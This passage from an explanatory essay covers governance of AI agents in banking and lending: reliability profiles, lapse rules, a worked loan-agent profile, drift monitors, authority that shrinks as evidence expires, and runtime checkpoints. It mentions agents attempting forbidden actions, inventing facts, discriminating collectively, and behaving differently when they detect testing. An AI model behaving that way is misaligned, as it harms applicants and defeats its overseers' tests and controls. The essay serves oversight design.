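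Each of the four parts of the boundary gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level. Suppose an outside assessor has verified an agent's field of use, actions and controls, but nobody has tested whether its reviewers pay attention. The average is 2.5, but the headline is Level 1 because if the reviewers approve everything, the agent has more autonomy than its profile shows, even if the evidence about its login is strong.

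The draft applies similar reasoning to test results through *floors*, which are pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. In its example, an agent that investigates alerts about financial crime fails if it invents a fact in a report or attempts a forbidden action such as closing a case, even if a control blocks the attempt. An agent could therefore complete 99% of its tasks correctly and still get no profile.

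### When a profile lapses

Both worked examples in the draft, the financial-crime agent and a coding agent, have profiles that last one month. A change can end a profile sooner. The changes that would ordinarily void one include:

- a new field of use
- a more consequential kind of action
- the removal of a critical control
- a new owner within the bank
- new ways for agents to delegate work to each other
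- a change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour the bank tested.

Other changes require only a partial retest, and cosmetic ones require none. The bank writes these rules in a form that software can read, so when a vendor ships a new model, the bank's inventory can mark the profile as suspended the same day, without anyone having to remember which tests the update affected.

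A one-month period doesn't suit lending well, because the example lender needs nearly 14 months to find out whether its loans default more often. No monthly profile could be based on new evidence about defaults. The lender would have to carry old evidence forward and show that it still applied, for instance by replaying past applications through the new version. It should also date each piece of evidence in the profile, because readers of a new profile could otherwise assume that all its evidence was equally recent.

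### A profile for the example lender

Hsu and colleagues include consumer lending among 52 possible uses but give no worked profile for it. The profile below is for a cautious first step, in which the agent approves small loans and underwriters still decide on refusals. The agent is T3 because it passes every application it can't approve to an underwriter.

| Part | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
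| Tier | T3: approves small personal loans that meet the lending policy and passes all other applications to an underwriter |
| Field of use | Unsecured personal loans of up to $5,000, for the present mix of applicants, while no economic trigger is active |
| Permitted actions | Read applications and credit reports, calculate debts and income, write to the loan file, send approvals |
| Prohibited actions | Refuse an applicant, release money, change the policy or its own permissions, create other agents |
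| Controls | A conventional score sets the cut-off; no more than 500 approvals a month; a log of every tool call; a tested stop switch |
| Floors | No attempted refusal or payment, no invented income or debts, and a handover in all 300 test cases outside its field |
| Assurance | Tier 2, field of use 2, actions 3, controls 2; headline Level 2 |
| Valid for | One month, or until the model, prompt, tools, policy or controls change materially |
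| Outside the claim | Fairness, default rates, larger loans and any power to refuse |

The field-of-use entry includes the economic triggers because the draft's description of a field of use doesn't mention economic conditions. If unemployment rose past the lender's limit, the agent would be working outside its boundary and the claim would no longer hold, even though the software hadn't changed.

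If the lender later wanted the agent to refuse applicants as well, it would need a new profile, because a refusal is more consequential.

### What the draft leaves out

The lender had to supply most of the numbers in that table. The draft requires an agent to recognise cases outside its field at a rate "above the mandatory threshold" but doesn't state the threshold. It also gives no minimum rejection rate for reviewers and no number of test runs. Hsu and colleagues list both among their research questions. By the rule of three, even the 300 test cases in the lender's profile would support only a claim that the agent misses at most 1% of cases outside its field.

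The draft also leaves fairness, explainability and consumer compliance to other frameworks. An agent could therefore hold a current Level 3 profile while approving far fewer people from one group. The lender would need the approval-rate test, the matched pairs and the random approvals of refused applicants as separate conditions.

Agent Reliability Profiles are still a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no results from real deployments. They plan to start by checking whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They have not shown that agents with better profiles cause fewer incidents, but they list this as another question to study.

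### Agents that discriminate together

Testing each agent for fairness separately may not be enough either. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 credit agents deciding on applicants from two groups. The three work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory but write in their own names. Both groups were equally creditworthy, but one had thin credit files, so the agents' estimates for it were less certain. Each agent marked an applicant down for uncertainty:

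adjusted score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

Uncertainty was 0.30 for the group with full files and 0.65 for the group with thin ones. Suppose one applicant from each group has an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60, and the agent uses a made-up cut-off of 0.45. If caution is 0.1, their adjusted scores are 0.57 and 0.535, and both get loans. If caution rises to 0.3, the scores are 0.51 and 0.405, and the agent refuses the applicant with the thin file.

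In the simulation, all the agents grew more cautious in response to the same signal about losses, and the gap in approval rates widened from 5 to 41 percentage points. Each agent still passed its own check on every decision, because the check tested only whether applicants with the same adjusted score got the same answer.

The simulation provides limited evidence about groups of agents because a single agent using this formula would produce the same kind of gap. The main fault is therefore in the check, which accepted the adjusted score as fair. The lender would have found the problem by measuring each agent's approval-rate ratio. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the result depends on shared signals and unequal measurement, and that it doesn't show agents developing a strategy together.

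The case is stronger when agents work in sequence. Suppose one agent checks identities, a second verifies income and a third decides on credit. At each stage, the protected group's pass rate is 92% of the rate for other applicants, so each agent meets even the Upstart monitor's threshold of 0.90. But the ratios multiply across the three stages to 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule. The lender therefore has to measure the ratio from the first application to the final decision, and count people who drop out along the way.

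The researchers propose monitoring the combined result and reducing the agents' authority when it passes a limit. In the simulation, this held the gap at 5.2 points, slightly above the limit of 5. But the monitor had data on every applicant's group and the exact gap at each step, while a real lender would have to work with estimates and delays. An American lender would also need legal advice before adjusting its agents in response to a racial gap.

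They also propose monitoring changes in agents' mix of actions, even when each action is allowed. In a second simulation, agents' behaviour first shifted among permitted actions and only later moved towards a forbidden one. A monitor that compared the actual mix with the expected one typically raised the alarm 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The simulation was designed to produce the early shift, so it doesn't show how often real agents' behaviour shifts in this way before a violation.

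### Conditions for more authority

A profile records what an agent may do now, but the draft, unlike two other proposals from 2026, has no rule for when a bank should let the agent do more. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that gains autonomy one skill at a time as people correct it less often. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), an agent's authority depends on whether the evidence for granting it still applies.

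| Proposal | What the agent needs before it gains authority | What reduces its authority |
|---|---|---|
| De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | A person's documented approval, independent validation for important uses, stress tests, stable conditions, a way to reverse the change, a time limit and recertification | A violation, a shift in the agents' combined behaviour, or repeated approaches to the limits of their authority |
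| Weber and Taneja | A correction rate below a set limit and lower than three test windows earlier, acceptable quality scores where a validated scorer exists, and a person's authorisation | An excessive correction rate or too much uncertainty, automatically |
| Shajari | Valid evidence that applies to present conditions, within a ceiling that a person has set | Evidence that expires or stops applying |

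Weber and Taneja's rule needs adjusting because an agent that people never corrected in either window would fail it, as its correction rate did not fall. The lender could require improvement only from agents whose correction rate is still above the limit. Weber and Taneja warn that few corrections may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planted errors for the same reason as Hsu and colleagues.

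The Santander list is the most useful for the example lender because it requires a time limit on the AI's authority and a way to withdraw it. The list doesn't set specific thresholds, but the lender already has candidates for several: 300 refusals without an error, an approval-rate ratio above 0.80 and replays of two past downturns.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues add the condition that human reviewers stay skilled, because an underwriter who hasn't judged an application for years can't properly review an agent's work. They would have the bank measure reviewers' skill before it automates the task, then give those reviewers regular practice on realistic cases. This matters for any lender that plans to bring reviewers back when a trigger goes off.

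### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari distinguishes evidence that is *valid* from evidence that is *applicable*. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid after markets become turbulent, but it is no longer applicable as support for letting the agent trade. Shajari's software records which permissions depend on which evidence and recalculates the permissions when a relevant condition changes.

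Shajari tried this on a version of an open-source trading program connected to a simulated broker. The model, instructions, tools and passwords stayed the same throughout, and only the description of the market changed:

| Market conditions | Largest order | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, as in the earlier tests | $10,000 | Place live orders by itself |
| Unfamiliar | $1,000 | Propose practice orders for a person to approve |
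| Normal again | Restored | Place live orders by itself |

The $10,000 limit was below the $30,000 ceiling that the agent's owner had set. In a second test, two owners had the same evidence but different policies. After the same change in the market, the cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The right amount of authority therefore depends on how much risk the owner accepts as well as on the evidence. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme affected no permissions.

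The software also numbered each version of the agent's authority. When the agent obtained permission for an order under version 1 and the market then changed, the software rejected the order before it reached the broker because version 2 was in force.

These were scripted tests of whether the software followed its rules. Shajari told the software that the market had changed, so the tests don't show that it could have noticed the change by itself, or that smaller limits would have prevented losses. Somebody also has to list in advance which evidence depends on which conditions. At Zillow, a system like this would have helped only if the company had recorded that its accuracy figures depended on rapidly rising prices.

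For lending, it is probably safer to reduce an AI's authority automatically but have a person decide when to restore it. A trader can see within a day that markets have calmed, but if borrowers' missed payments return to normal for a month, the lender may only be seeing the effect of a relief programme.

### Checks at the moment of action

Permission can lapse between an agent's decision and its effect. Kurz and colleagues tested this with constructed histories in which a bank's authority for a payment could change after the payment passed its assessment but before its release. A check at release blocked the payment in 123 histories. Software that relied on the earlier assessment released it in 23 of those. Two payments can also be acceptable separately but not together. If a bank has used 20 units of a 100-unit limit, either of two 60-unit payments would fit, but both would take the total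 to 140.

Singapore has a framework for such checks, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it on 3 July 2026 with financial institutions and technology companies, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. The agent must declare the action it proposes, and the system then checks that the agent has authority and assesses the action before letting it proceed. Some actions go to a person for review, and the system records each decision. Fintech News Singapore lists approving credit applications among the actions such agents may take.

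SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie notes that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require. Hsu and colleagues see it as a complement to their profiles. The profile describes a limit that outsiders can examine, and the checkpoint enforces that limit. Its records show whether the limit held.

A checkpoint works best for rules that software can apply to a single action, such as blocking a loan above $5,000 or a payment to an unapproved account. It can't detect that the agent has misread a payslip, because a mistaken approval within the limits looks the same as a correct one. The lender would still need underwriters to examine a sample of approvals.

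### Cost, self-reporting and false assurance

Frequent renewal could use up much of the time a lender saves by removing reviewers. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 2,000 approvals a month takes about 670 hours. If each monthly renewal required an underwriter to recheck 300 approvals and an auditor to reconstruct another 300, that would take 325 hours, nearly half the saving. Renewing quarterly would reduce that share to about a sixth. A lender a tenth of the size would save only 67 hours a month, and its 200 monthly approvals would be too few for either the recheck or the reconstruction.

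The lender could renew some evidence monthly with automated tests and repeat manual tests quarterly, or sooner after a material change. Hsu and colleagues also suggest that banks whose staff build agents on a shared platform obtain one verified profile of the platform's controls for all those agents to rely on. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, so a separate manual profile for each agent would be impractical there. But a fault in the platform's profile would void every profile that relies on it.

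Self-reporting is harder to fix. The bank itself produces the evidence for Levels 1 and 2, and it has a reason to describe its agent favourably. Hsu and colleagues would treat claims without evidence as unprofiled, and they expect tests to expose some false descriptions, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this is enough. Level 3 adds an outside assessor, but the draft doesn't specify who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues face the same problem because they are bank employees studying their own kind of system. They recommend that a bank register its hypotheses before testing, give outside researchers the right to publish whatever they find, and let regulators see the raw records. A lender could register its hypotheses at almost no cost.

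The most serious risk is that people will read more into a profile than it contains. "Level 3" describes who tested the claim, but it sounds like a high grade for the agent. An agent with a narrow, well-verified claim may still make poor lending decisions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a bank can adopt the documents of good governance without practising it, and that these documents could make a harmful system look legitimate. Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which would make even an honest profile too favourable.

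Profiles can still be useful despite this risk, since a lender without one may not know what its agent can do. But because of the risk, a profile should show the subjects it excludes as prominently as the headline level. A manager deciding whether to let the example lender's agent refuse applicants should see "fairness: not assessed" and "defaults: no results yet" on the first page.
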